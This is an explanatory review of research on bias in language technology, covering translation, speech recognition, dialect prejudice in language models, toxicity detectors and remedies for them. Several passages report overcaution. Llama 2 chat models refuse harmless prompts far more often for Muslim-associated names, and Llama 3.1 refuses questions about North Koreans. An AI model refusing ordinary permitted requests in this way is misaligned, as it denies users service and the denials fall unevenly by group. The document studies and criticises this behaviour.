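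The study shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. All the refusals came from one small model, and it may have refused some questions about North Koreans because of international sanctions rather than prejudice. But the paper cites a 2024 study in which Llama 2 refused harmless prompts with Muslim-associated names far more often than those with white-associated names. It also cites a 2026 paper arguing that question-answering benchmarks for fairness count refusals in a model's favour.

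In this case, an ordinary performance measure reveals a harm that the bias measures miss. Counting each refusal as a failure to answer and comparing the failure rates between groups would have shown the gap. An overall rate wouldn't be enough. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 "rarely over-refused benign requests", which is good for users in general, but the few refusals could still fall mostly on one group.

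### Why testers do not use published measures

The 12 testers interviewed for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* had many measures to choose from, but no more than two of them used the same published measure. Those who agreed to talk may have had more trouble than most. The researchers sent unsolicited emails to 73 people and got only one interview that way, so they don't estimate how common the problems are.

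Many of the testers doubted that the measures worked. One examined a dataset for detecting gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many of the examples merely contained gendered words. Another said that every public benchmark the team used had some rows that made no sense. Half were uncomfortable using any public dataset, because developers rarely disclose their training data, which may already include the questions.

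All the participants had rejected measures that didn't suit their own product. A tester of workplace software needed situations that arise at work, and a general list of racial stereotypes may have little to do with what a particular program gets wrong. The scores were also hard to interpret. One participant said "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem. The researchers suggest that anyone who publishes a measure should also publish the range of scores it gives on known datasets and explain, for example, what 0.3 means compared with 0.8.

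Some obstacles had more to do with employers than with the measures. Licensing and security rules kept testers from using some datasets and tools. One company wanted about 30 test cases that a system must always pass, and it is unclear how to get those from a benchmark with thousands of questions. Some testers gave low priority to measuring a harm if they had no clear way to fix it. Four said they had little incentive to measure representational harms, especially compared with harms such as unequal quality of service. A company that measures only quality of service will learn about how well its product works for different people, but it will need separate tests to find out whether the product stereotypes them.

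## Whether measured gaps turn into harm to people

Researchers rarely find out how a system's failures affect the people who use it. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) found 105 papers on gender in machine translation in the ACL Anthology. Only 24 of them relied on people to assess bias, and in 18 of those the people, often expert linguists, judged the translations rather than used them.

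### Correcting translations

Savoldi and colleagues had 88 people correct Google Translate output to find out how biased translations affect users. The sentences came from Wikipedia biographies and recorded talks, and each referred to a person. Participants fixed serious errors and made sure that the sentence referred to a woman or to a man, as instructed. Each participant corrected about 15 sentences to refer to women and about 15 to refer to men, without knowing what the study was about. In five of the six sets, the feminine and masculine versions started from the same translation. In the sixth, the English sentences came in "she" and "he" versions.

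| Set of 250 sentences | Does the English show gender? | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences edited, feminine | Sentences edited, masculine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian, biographies | Yes | 2h 58m | 2h 11m | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, talks | No | 2h 33m | 1h 27m | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, biographies | No | 2h 38m | 0h 57m | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, biographies | No | 2h 13m | 1h 13m | 242 | 93 |
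| German, biographies | No | 2h 12m | 0h 30m | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, biographies (students) | No | 2h 08m | 0h 29m | 242 | 38 |

Professional translators did all but the last set. On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long as the masculine ones and needed about 13 edits per 100 words, compared with 4. Savoldi and colleagues describe the difference in edits as fourfold, but the ratio of their averages is 3.2.

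The ratio of times probably overstates the difference in total work. A sentence that an editor left unchanged counted as taking no time, although the editor still had to read it. Many more of the masculine sentences needed no change. If reading an unchanged sentence takes ten seconds, the feminine versions took about one and a half times as long as the masculine ones.

The gap was smallest where the English showed the person's gender, as in "She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore". In the other sets, the English might say only that Hatoyama worked as an assistant professor. A masculine translation of that sentence is grammatical and may be right, so an accuracy test wouldn't mark it as wrong. Someone who needs the feminine version still has to correct it. Much of the extra work in this study therefore comes from translations like these.

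Savoldi and colleagues also estimated who would pay for the extra work. Under one common pricing scheme, a client pays 35% of the full rate per word if the text needs fewer than 10 edits per 100 words, and 40% if it needs between 10 and 20. For the three Italian sets that professionals edited, the feminine version would cost €202.63 and the masculine one €177.30. This estimate is fragile because the feminine versions needed 10.9 edits per 100 words, and at 9.9 the prices would have been the same. Under another scheme, the client pays a fixed price per word, so the extra work is unpaid and falls on a translator who may be neither a woman nor anyone the text describes.

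The usual automatic measure of bias was only weakly related to this extra editing and time. It is the difference between two scores, one for how much wording a translation shares with a correct feminine version and one for how much it shares with a correct masculine version. Across sentences, this difference had a correlation of −0.19 with the extra edits and −0.18 with the extra time. The correlations are negative because a higher score means a better translation. The bias measure accounts for less than 4% of the variation in extra work, so it is a poor guide to which sentences will give a user the most extra work. It could still be a good guide to which of two translation programs is better for women, but the study covered only one program, so it provides no evidence on this.

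The participants also corrected text about other people, in sentences chosen because they mention someone's gender or because the translation has to express it. The results apply better to CVs and biographies than to texts such as instruction manuals. Savoldi and colleagues think ordinary users would fare worse than translators, since they might not notice a wrong form or know how to fix it.

### When everyone hears the same errors

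The extra editing that an error causes is easy to time, but the error's effect on someone's mood or confidence is harder to measure and may differ between people. Wenzel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* Microaggressions are what psychologists call small everyday slights.

The researchers recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans who regularly used voice assistants and told them they were trying out a new one, but the researchers were choosing every reply from a script. Half of the participants got five wrong replies out of 14, and the other half got one. In the first group, a request for "Hello" by Lionel Richie got the reply that "Hello" by Adele was playing, and a request for a 30-second timer got one for 13 seconds. Afterwards, all participants filled in standard psychological questionnaires, much as Chien and Danks propose.

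Black participants who heard more errors were more self-conscious than those who heard only one. They were also in a less positive mood and had lower self-esteem, both as individuals and as members of their social groups. They rated the assistant 4.46 on average, against 5.30 from Black participants who heard one error, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. White participants rated the error-prone assistant slightly higher (5.06 against 4.77), but that difference could easily be chance. Their individual self-esteem was also lower when they heard more errors, but by less.

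Since the errors were identical, there was no performance gap between Black and white participants who heard the same script. Equalising error rates might therefore not equalise the harm. Wenzel and colleagues attribute the difference in harm to stereotypes that a misunderstanding can bring to mind. Past experience may also matter, because people whom speech recognition has often misheard may find another failure more discouraging. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

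The experiment by Wenzel and colleagues doesn't show how much harm the real performance gap does. They based the higher of their two error rates on an earlier finding that speech recognition got 35% of Black speakers' words wrong, but a system that gets a third of words wrong may not fail a third of requests. Their lower rate, 7%, was also well below the 19% of words that systems got wrong for white speakers. Each group had only about 27 people, who answered the questions immediately, so the study doesn't show how long the effects lasted.

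Research in more natural conditions supports this. Mengesha, Sublewski and Tuennerman (2021), in *I don't think these devices are very culturally sensitive*, studied African American users' accounts of speech recognition errors. According to Wenzel and colleagues, these users felt that the technology wasn't designed for them and that they had to change how they spoke to make it work. Changing their speech lowers the recorded error rate without improving the system, as it does when AAE speakers change how they write to avoid losing posts.

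### Invented sentences in transcripts

Errors that count equally in a performance score can also do very different amounts of harm. The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate:

(words replaced + words left out + words added) / words spoken

Two transcripts of the same 100 spoken words can both have a word error rate of 10% but contain very different errors. One might have ten words slightly wrong, such as "take" for "pick". The other might have all 100 words right but add a ten-word sentence accusing somebody of murder.

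In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that such additions do happen. In April and May 2023, they ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In 187 recordings (1.4%), Whisper added words that nobody had said. One speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript went on to mention a "terror knife" and someone who "killed a number of people".

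Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful:

| Kind of harm | What Whisper invented | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violence | Killings and injuries, sexual innuendo, stereotypes | 19% |
| False associations | Names, relationships, illnesses | 13% |
| False authority | The language of broadcasters and YouTubers, website links | 8% |

The last row includes phrases like "Thank you for watching!", which would be out of place in a medical record but probably wouldn't hurt anyone. But the researchers probably missed some inventions, because they looked only for ones that changed when they ran the same recording twice. Their figures imply about one harmful invention in every 220 transcripts. The recordings lasted ten seconds on average, so if Whisper behaved the same way on longer recordings, an hour of speech would produce one or two harmful inventions.

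Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. That gap of half a percentage point could easily go unnoticed in an overall error rate, but it may still matter if a hiring manager reads an interview transcript. Readers can often guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but a fluent invented sentence gives them no sign that the speaker never said it.

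Silence is a likely cause of the invented text. On average, recordings of people with aphasia contained little or no speech for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for other speakers, and recordings with longer pauses were more likely to produce invented text. This is an ordinary engineering problem, and OpenAI's updates to Whisper seem to have reduced it. By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. But nine of those 12 were of people with aphasia, so the relative gap may have grown while the total fell.

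Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text from systems by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But their reported comparison covers only the 187 recordings that had caused trouble for Whisper, so it could have missed recordings that cause trouble for the other systems. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four systems from other developers on noise recordings that should have produced no text, and the systems produced text for 25% to 36% of them. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier 1.4%, which came from recordings that all contained speech.

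### Judging people by their dialect

An employer can check a doubtful transcript against the recording, but has nothing comparable to check when a language model associates traits with someone based on how they write. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) studied these associations in 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers gave each model a tweet in African American English or standard English and asked about its writer, without mentioning race. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

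The models associated AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they also gave harsher verdicts:

| Outcome | AAE | Standard English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death rather than life in prison, for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

These figures combine two kinds of test. One used pairs of tweets that were translations of each other. The other used unrelated tweets from different groups of users, so the content differed as well as the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues report that the results were consistent overall.

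When asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded with positive adjectives such as "brilliant". When given only text in African American English, the same models associated its speakers with negative traits such as laziness, so a test that named the group would have missed the problem. Training on human feedback, which developers use partly to remove offensive answers, had made the direct answers more favourable but had no clear effect on the associations with dialect.

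Later researchers have found similar patterns in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 16 of 19 models rated speakers of African American English (AAE) as less intelligent, and 18 rated them as more toxic. The study tested each model on 16 questions, and 121 of the 304 tests showed statistically significant differences. Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with significant differences on 15 questions. It gave AAE speakers a 22% probability of having been in prison, compared with zero for speakers of standard English.

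*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) asked smaller models to pick jobs for writers. Claude Haiku picked janitor 14 times and software engineer once for speakers of African American English, compared with janitor eight times and software engineer seven times for speakers of standard English. The numbers are small, but the direction matches Hofmann and colleagues' results.

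The way people use a model can change the size of its bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, each pair expressing the same message in two dialects, for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models favoured standard English when they rated the tweets separately, and favoured it more strongly when they rated them side by side. Naming the dialects increased the bias further, which differs from what Hofmann and colleagues found when they named the racial group. Employers often compare applicants with each other, so tests of one text at a time may understate the risk in hiring. But two applicants would rarely write the same message in different dialects, and the similarity within each pair may itself make the dialect difference more prominent.

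### From a model's judgement to a decision

Hofmann and colleagues say they found "substantial allocational harms", but no applicant or defendant in their experiments was real. What they found is a tendency that would cause such harms if people relied on these models to make decisions. The other studies are closer to ordinary life in some respects, but each also leaves out a step:

| Study | What was real | What the researchers did not observe |
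| --- | --- | --- |
| Savoldi and colleagues | The translations and the work of correcting them | People translating text about themselves |
| Wenzel and colleagues | The users and their reactions | An ordinary assistant, or effects after the session |
| Koenecke and colleagues | The speech and the transcripts | Anyone acting on a transcript |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Many of the tweets | A decision about an actual person |

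A model's preference can matter more when people want something scarce. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives emails asking for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. When a single request arrived, every model granted it, whatever the person's country. When two requests arrived and the model could grant only one, the models showed clear preferences. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South (mostly poorer countries), while two small models favoured people from the Global North.

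The large models' preference mostly followed national income, favoring requests from poorer countries, and was weak or absent when both countries were equally rich. Someone who thinks a scarce article should go to the person least able to pay for it would call this fair. But a researcher from a rich country who is passed over still loses out, and a test of accuracy can't settle whether the choice was wrong, because there was no correct request to grant.

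These choices were also hypothetical, but people make similar ones in real life. AlDahoul and colleagues cite an experiment with real emails in which signs of the sender's race affected whether academics responded to requests for articles.

An invented hiring case shows how much scarcity can matter. Suppose a model scores applicants from two equally able groups. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the model penalizes a dialect, which lowers one group's average by a fifth of a standard deviation. The employer applies one cutoff to everyone.

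| Group 1 accepted | Group 2 accepted | Group 2's chances relative to group 1's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 86% | 96% |
| 50% | 42% | 84% |
| 10% | 7% | 69% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 58% |

The gap in scores is the same in every row, but it hardly matters if the employer interviews nearly everyone. If the employer interviews only one applicant in a hundred, members of group 2 have little more than half the chance of an interview that they should have.

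People may also overrule a model. If a judge followed the model's verdict in half of all cases and ignored dialect in the rest, the difference in conviction rates that Hofmann and colleagues found would fall from 6.6 percentage points to 3.3. But the judge may share the model's bias. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who heard a Black man give an alibi found him more criminal and less trustworthy when he used AAE. AlDahoul and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people can rely too heavily on AI recommendations, depending on their expertise and the difficulty of the task. Human review therefore reduces the harm only if the reviewers notice the bias and disagree with it.

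### When a performance gap is a good proxy

The harm that a system's errors do to a group is roughly

number of errors × average harm per error

The performance gap is a good proxy for the difference in harm if an error harms everyone about equally. Suppose a voice assistant fails on 20 of every 100 requests from group 1 and 30 of every 100 from group 2. If each failure wastes ten seconds, group 1 loses 200 seconds per 100 requests and group 2 loses 300, so the time lost is exactly proportional to the error rate.

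Now suppose that members of group 2 usually have to repeat themselves twice, so they lose 20 seconds per failure and 600 seconds in total. If the developer reduces their failures to 20, the performance gap disappears, but they still lose 400 seconds, compared with group 1's 200. Wenzel and colleagues' results suggest that the same number of failures can also lower one group's self-esteem more than another's.

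The assumption that all errors do equal harm is most reasonable when the errors are alike and have the same immediate effect on everyone, as when a platform automatically deletes every post its detector flags. It is less reliable even for a routine task like correcting translations. Savoldi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.54 between the extra edits that a feminine version needed and the extra time it took. Some small corrections need a lot of thought. The assumption fails badly for transcripts, because inserting a crime that the speaker never mentioned can matter more than many misspellings.

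A performance gap can't stand in for harm when there is no correct answer to compare with, as with translations of sentences that left a person's gender open and the jobs that models assigned to the writers of tweets. A developer could instead measure how well a model handles AAE and hope that better performance brings fairer treatment. Hofmann and colleagues tested this by comparing models of different sizes. The larger ones were better at predicting AAE text but had stronger negative stereotypes about the people who write it. A developer who tracked only performance would have thought the larger models were better for AAE speakers. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold today.

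## What each framing recommends as a remedy

When a translation program refers to women doctors as men, its developer can retrain it to address the complaint that it makes mistakes. If the complaint is that the program picks a gender only the user knows, the developer can offer users a choice of translations. The developer can also stop using the program for texts about people.

### Fine-tuning on 388 sentences

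In the English–German data that Saunders and Byrne used, sentences with male words outnumber those with female words by 2.4 to one. An obvious remedy is to balance the data and retrain the program, but this is slow. It is also hard to do well, because changing a person's gender in German means changing every word that agrees with it.

Saunders and Byrne borrowed a method from domain adaptation that requires less computation. Developers often adapt a general translation program to medical or legal text by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on a small sample of such text. Saunders and Byrne treated text without gender bias as one more domain. They put 194 professions into the sentence "The [profession] finished [his/her] work", which gave them 388 sentences, half with "his" and half with "her". Fine-tuning took minutes on a single graphics processor.

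They measured gender accuracy on WinoMT and general quality by BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a program's translations match human ones. The German results were:

| Version of the program | Right gender | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 60.1% | 42.7 |
| Fine-tuned on real sentences plus gender-swapped copies | 64.0% | 42.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the 388 sentences, stopped early | 78.3% | 40.8 |
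| Fine-tuned on the 388 sentences for longer | 85.3% | 36.5 |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty for forgetting | 74.2% | 42.2 |
| Original translation, with only its genders revised | 81.7% | 42.5 |

The longer the program trained on the 388 sentences, the more it forgot about the rest of the language. The penalty in the fifth row limits this by changing what the program tries to minimise:

L′ = L + λ Σ_j F_j (θ_j − θ_j^B)²

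L is the ordinary training loss, θ_j is one of the program's adjustable numbers, and θ_j^B is its value before fine-tuning. F_j estimates how much the original program depends on that number, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is therefore small for changing unimportant numbers and large for changing important ones.

In the last row, the original program translates the sentence first. A second program lists every version of that translation that differs only in gendered forms, such as "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin", and the fine-tuned model picks one. Since the model can change only the gendered forms, its forgetting does little damage. The method also works on other companies' programs, because it needs only their translations. Saunders and Byrne applied it to German output from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and SYSTRAN. Gender accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 74.1% before and from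 78.4% to 82.0% afterwards.

The Spanish results show that a remedy can improve one measure of bias while appearing to worsen another. Because the original Spanish program translated almost everyone as male, its accuracy for people in stereotypical and unstereotypical jobs differed by only 2.0 points. Fine-tuning raised its overall gender accuracy from 49.6% to 68.6%, but it also made the program 8.7 points more accurate for people in unstereotypical jobs than for those in stereotypical ones. Saunders and Byrne describe the improvement as consistent across all their measures, but this gap widened. A developer who looked only at the gap might have rejected a program that got gender right far more often.

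The survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes how other researchers have fine-tuned programs on naturally occurring sentences and added tags that specify which gender to use.

### Offering both genders

Saunders and Byrne aim to fix only errors where the sentence itself shows the person's gender. They give "The doctor had been busy" as an example of a case they don't address. *Gender, names and other mysteries* (2023) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to such sentences, given how common they are in real text. *ConGA* (2026) tested two recent translation models and found that both still default to the masculine when the English doesn't indicate gender.

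Improving a program on clear sentences doesn't necessarily improve it on ambiguous ones. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, argue that a program should be confident about a person's gender when the sentence shows it and uncertain when it doesn't. They tested a remedy that removes gender associations from a program's encodings of profession words, and found that it affected the two kinds of sentence independently. This finding may not hold for Saunders and Byrne's method, because the remedy tested was weaker than fine-tuning and changed gender accuracy by less than one percentage point in each of four languages.

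Staliūnaitė and colleagues think that when a sentence is truly ambiguous, a program should ask for clarification or give several translations. Giving several is hard because the number of possibilities grows quickly. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four correct Spanish translations, since each person may be a man or a woman, and a sentence with *n* such people has 2ⁿ. Earlier systems offered only two, one with everyone masculine and one with everyone feminine.

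Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, mostly researchers at Apple, avoid writing out every version. Their program produces one translation with a choice at each gendered phrase:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

It also links each phrase to a person, so choosing a female secretary changes "enojado" to "enojada" as well. To make enough training data, they used Saunders and Byrne's method of revising only the genders in a translation.

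For Spanish, 94.3% of the sentences for which the program offered a choice were ambiguous, and it offered a choice for 92% of the ambiguous sentences. For Russian, the figures were 80.7% and 77.2%. General quality didn't change for German or Spanish and fell by 0.3 to 0.7 BLEU points for the other four languages. The choices were less reliable. Even in Spanish, the program produced only 66.4% of the gendered phrases in the human reference translations, though some of its other phrases may have been correct but worded differently.

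Someone who cares only about accuracy on WinoMT has little reason to build a program that offers both masculine and feminine translations, since either gender is correct in an ambiguous sentence. Garg and colleagues justify it by two harms of a single default: it can repeat a stereotype, and it serves people badly if they need the other form. Offering a choice should spare those users some of the correcting that Savoldi and colleagues timed, but Garg and colleagues tested the translations and not users, so the time saved is unknown. Users also have to know the gender of the person described, and the program offers nothing for someone who is neither a man nor a woman.

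### Reweighting toxic comments

Zhang and colleagues wanted toxicity detectors to stop treating identity words as signs of abuse. Their method keeps every comment and every label but changes how much each comment counts during training. A comment's weight is

w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

P(y | z) is the share of comments mentioning identity z that have label y. Q(y) is the share that would have label y in their imagined world without discrimination. They set Q(y) to the share of comments with label y in the whole collection.

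Take the 868 comments containing "gay", of which 57.4% have the label "toxic", against 9.6% of all comments. Ignoring the other details that Zhang and colleagues include, such as a comment's length, the weights are

toxic: 9.6 / 57.4 = 0.17

harmless: 90.4 / 42.6 = 2.12

Each harmless comment then counts nearly 13 times as much as each toxic one. The 498 toxic comments count as about 83, and the 370 harmless ones as about 785, so the weighted share of toxic comments is 9.6%. The word "gay" no longer helps a model predict the label.

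Zhang and colleagues tried reweighting on a collection of 1.8 million comments. They tested the detector on template sentences with 50 identity terms. Before reweighting, the rate at which it flagged harmless sentences for each term differed from the overall rate by about 6.2 percentage points on average. Reweighting cut this difference to 0.2 points. The average difference in the rate at which the detector missed toxic sentences fell only from 6.6 to 5.1 points, which could be chance.

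The loss in accuracy was small. A common score for detectors is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one. On ordinary comments, this score fell from 0.928 to 0.922. Some loss is expected, because those comments have the same skew as the training data and the detector could no longer use that skew to make predictions. On the template sentences, where identity words do not predict toxicity, the score rose from 0.993 to 0.999.

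Reweighting needs no new comments. An older remedy by Dixon and colleagues adds harmless comments that mention the groups, but people have to find and label those comments. Another remedy swaps "he" and "she" in existing comments, which can produce sentences like "He gives birth."

### Questioning the labels

Zhang and colleagues assume that the comments in the collection are labeled correctly but that the mix of comments is wrong. That assumption is plausible for many comments containing "gay", since the word does appear in insults, but less plausible when annotators misjudge a dialect.

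Suppose a developer reweights tweets in AAE in the same way. In this invented example, 10 of 100 such tweets are offensive, but annotators mark those 10 and another 30 as offensive. They mark 10% of all tweets as offensive.

| | Marked offensive | Marked harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tweets | 40 (10 rightly, 30 wrongly) | 60 |
| Weight of each | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Weighted total | 10 (2.5 rightly, 7.5 wrongly) | 90 |

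The weighted share of offensive tweets is now correct, but three quarters of it still comes from harmless tweets mislabeled as offensive. Both these mistakes and the real abuse count for less than before, so the detector should raise fewer false alarms but may miss more abuse.

Sap and colleagues tried to change the labels instead. They had people judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgements of each tweet in each of three conditions. One set of annotators learned nothing about the author, another saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third received instructions to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in AAE:

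| What annotators considered | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The drops in the first column are too large to be chance. In the second column, this is true only of the information about race.

A lower figure isn't necessarily more correct. About 75% of the annotators who gave their race were white, and Sap and colleagues warn that some may have answered more kindly to avoid seeming prejudiced. They had no independent standard for which tweets were offensive, and they don't report training a detector on the new labels. The experiment therefore shows that the labels depend on what annotators know about a tweet's author, but not how much the new labels would improve a detector.

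Their other results explain why a developer might never think to question the labels. They trained a detector on an existing collection, and its answers matched the collection's own labels for 94.3% of the AAE tweets and 87.5% of the tweets in white-aligned English. By that measure, the detector served AAE speakers better, and a developer trying to raise worst-group accuracy would have worked on white-aligned English. But the detector also marked 46.3% of the harmless AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the harmless white-aligned ones. Its accuracy on AAE was high because so many AAE tweets in the collection are labeled offensive.

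Zhang and colleagues want a model to ignore demographic identity, while Sap and colleagues ask annotators to consider it. These remedies are compatible if the first applies to the people a comment mentions and the second to the person who wrote it. A sentence shouldn't count as abusive just because it contains the word "gay", but who is speaking can change what a word means, as with a slur that a group has reclaimed.

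### Changing the task or withdrawing the system

In Sap and colleagues' table, annotators who saw only the tweet answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether it could offend anyone, and 26.9% of the time when asked whether it offended them personally. Changing the question lowered the share of "yes" answers more than either kind of information about the tweet's author did. Answers to the personal question depend more on who the annotators are, so a platform that used it would have good reason to hire people who speak AAE.

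A platform could also leave its detector unchanged and have people check each flagged post before removing it. If the detector flags 17% of a million harmless posts and each check takes a minute, the platform must pay for more than 2,800 hours of work. The reviewers may also share the annotators' prejudices.

*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) mentions two companies that took simpler steps. After Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, Google removed the label. This prevents that particular insult, but the software can no longer label pictures of actual gorillas. Amazon scrapped a program for screening résumés after it penalised experience with organisations such as "Women Who Code".

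Withdrawing a program ends the harm it does, but recruiters then have to screen the résumés themselves. Suppose Amazon's program wrongly rejected 30% of qualified women. Withdrawing it helps women if the recruiters wrongly reject 20%, but hurts them if the recruiters wrongly reject 40%. Andrus and Villeneuve give no figures for what happened after the withdrawal. The case for withdrawal is stronger when the objection is to the use itself, as with the prison that searches phone calls, because making the program more accurate wouldn't address that objection. Andrus and Villeneuve, like Kalluri, think that work on bias can draw attention away from such objections.

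They also discuss giving affected people control over data. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together how others may use it. In a data trust, an independent trustee manages it for them. Some Indigenous tribes have run their own data collection and rejected outsiders' definition of membership by "blood quantum", the supposed share of a person's ancestry that is Indigenous. This is evidence that participation can change the categories, but not that it makes a language system work better for anyone.

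Participation also has drawbacks. Members need some expertise to judge a proposed measure of fairness, and payment for data may attract mainly people who are short of money. Members can also expose people who never joined, because a company can use members' data to draw conclusions about similar people. Andrus and Villeneuve doubt that companies will accept such arrangements without outside pressure.

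### Safeguards that refuse people unequally

Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models to avoid toxic statements about social groups, and reported that the models produced none on ToxiGen, a standard test. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) examined what the models said instead. They took stereotypes from the examples used to build ToxiGen and wrote harmless prompts that might evoke them, such as "[name] got into the plane to". They then filled in names associated with different groups and labelled more than 21,000 replies by hand.

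With the name John, a model completed the sentence with a flight to Hawaii. With Mohammed, it declined, because it was "not appropriate to make references to harmful or violent acts". Nothing in the request concerned violence. Such refusals were more common for some names than for others:

| Llama 2 chat model | Refusals, Muslim-associated names | Refusals, white-associated names |
| --- | --- | --- |
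| 7B (smallest) | 22% | 2% |
| 13B | 27% | 4% |
| 70B (largest) | 40% | 26% |

Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that safeguards against representational harm produced quality-of-service harm. The largest model had the narrowest gap partly because it also refused many requests with white-associated names, so the narrow gap does not mean its service was better.

The table leaves out what they call harmful refusals, in which the model's explanation for refusing makes an insulting association, as in the reply about Mohammed. When these are counted, it is less clear how much representational harm the safeguards removed. The smallest Llama 1 model gave harmful answers 6% of the time. The Llama 2 chat model of the same size gave almost none, but 3% of its replies were harmful refusals, as were 9% of the largest model's. An automatic toxicity detector rated none of the replies toxic, presumably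 because they were polite.

The comparison between the two generations is imperfect because Llama 1 was not a chat model and got only the start of a sentence to continue, while the Llama 2 models also got instructions. This may explain some of the difference in refusals, but it can't explain the difference between Mohammed and John, since both names appeared in the same sentences with the same instructions.

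Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the problem persisted after Llama 2 but isn't inevitable. Kashif and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 refused far more requests about North Koreans than about Americans. They cite two other studies that found uneven refusals in the same model, one from 2025 in which it answered survey questions in the role of different people, and one from 2026 in which it received harmless prompts that mentioned particular groups. The other two models Kashif and colleagues tested never refused, but they sometimes began an answer with a reminder that they were only AI. This happened in 10 of 120 answers about Americans and 1 of 120 about North Koreans, so models aren't always more cautious about the same group.

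### Collecting data to equalise performance

A developer who wants to equalise performance between groups, for example by group-robust training, usually has to know who belongs to which group. Andrus and Villeneuve describe three ways to get this information. The developer can ask people, which gives the most accurate answers but leaves many gaps because people decline. The developer can pay someone to label people by group, which is expensive and less accurate. Or the developer can use software to guess, which is cheap and common but the most likely to be wrong.

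A company that guessed users' race from the dialect of their tweets would often misclassify people. Sap and colleagues estimated from the words in users' tweets how likely the tweets were to be in AAE. This estimate had a correlation of only 0.21 with whether users said they were African American. It was meant to detect a dialect, which many African Americans don't use on Twitter.

Poor guesses can hide the gap that the developer is trying to close. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a program misclassifies a share *e* of each. If these mistakes are unrelated to the system's errors, then

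measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

If the system fails 10% of one group and 20% of the other, and a quarter of the guesses about group membership are wrong, the measured failure rates will be 12.5% and 17.5%, so the measured gap will be half the real one.

Accurate data bring other dangers, because a record of someone's race, sexuality or immigration status can help people who want to discriminate against them. People can also put data to new uses. The US government built a program called PATTERN to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020, the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. People may respond to such risks by hiding information. Far fewer users of the dating app Grindr shared their HIV status after they learned that the company had passed this information to analytics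 firms.

Whoever holds the data can also decide what counts as fair. A company may choose the groups and the measure that make its product look good, or adjust the product until one particular gap between groups closes. Privacy techniques can hide who is in a dataset, usually by adding some error to the results, but they don't stop a company from choosing its own test of fairness or give the people in the dataset a say in how it is used.

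Andrus and Villeneuve don't conclude that companies should never collect such data. Without it, companies often learn about discrimination only when someone complains in public, and then rush to fix it. They suggest that small studies and interviews can sometimes reveal a problem without a large database. For speakers of AAE, this might mean asking a few hundred people to use a system and report what goes wrong, so the company wouldn't have to guess every user's race.

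### Advice for real systems

Researchers rarely explain how to put a remedy into practice. Of the 189 papers that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 163 introduced a new way to measure or reduce bias, but only 20 gave advice on implementing their findings in real systems. Many of the others published their code, but Ghosh and Wilson don't count this as advice, because a developer also needs to know in which situations a method works. Among the exceptions, they praise a study of image generators that came with a public tool for comparing how different generators depict professions.

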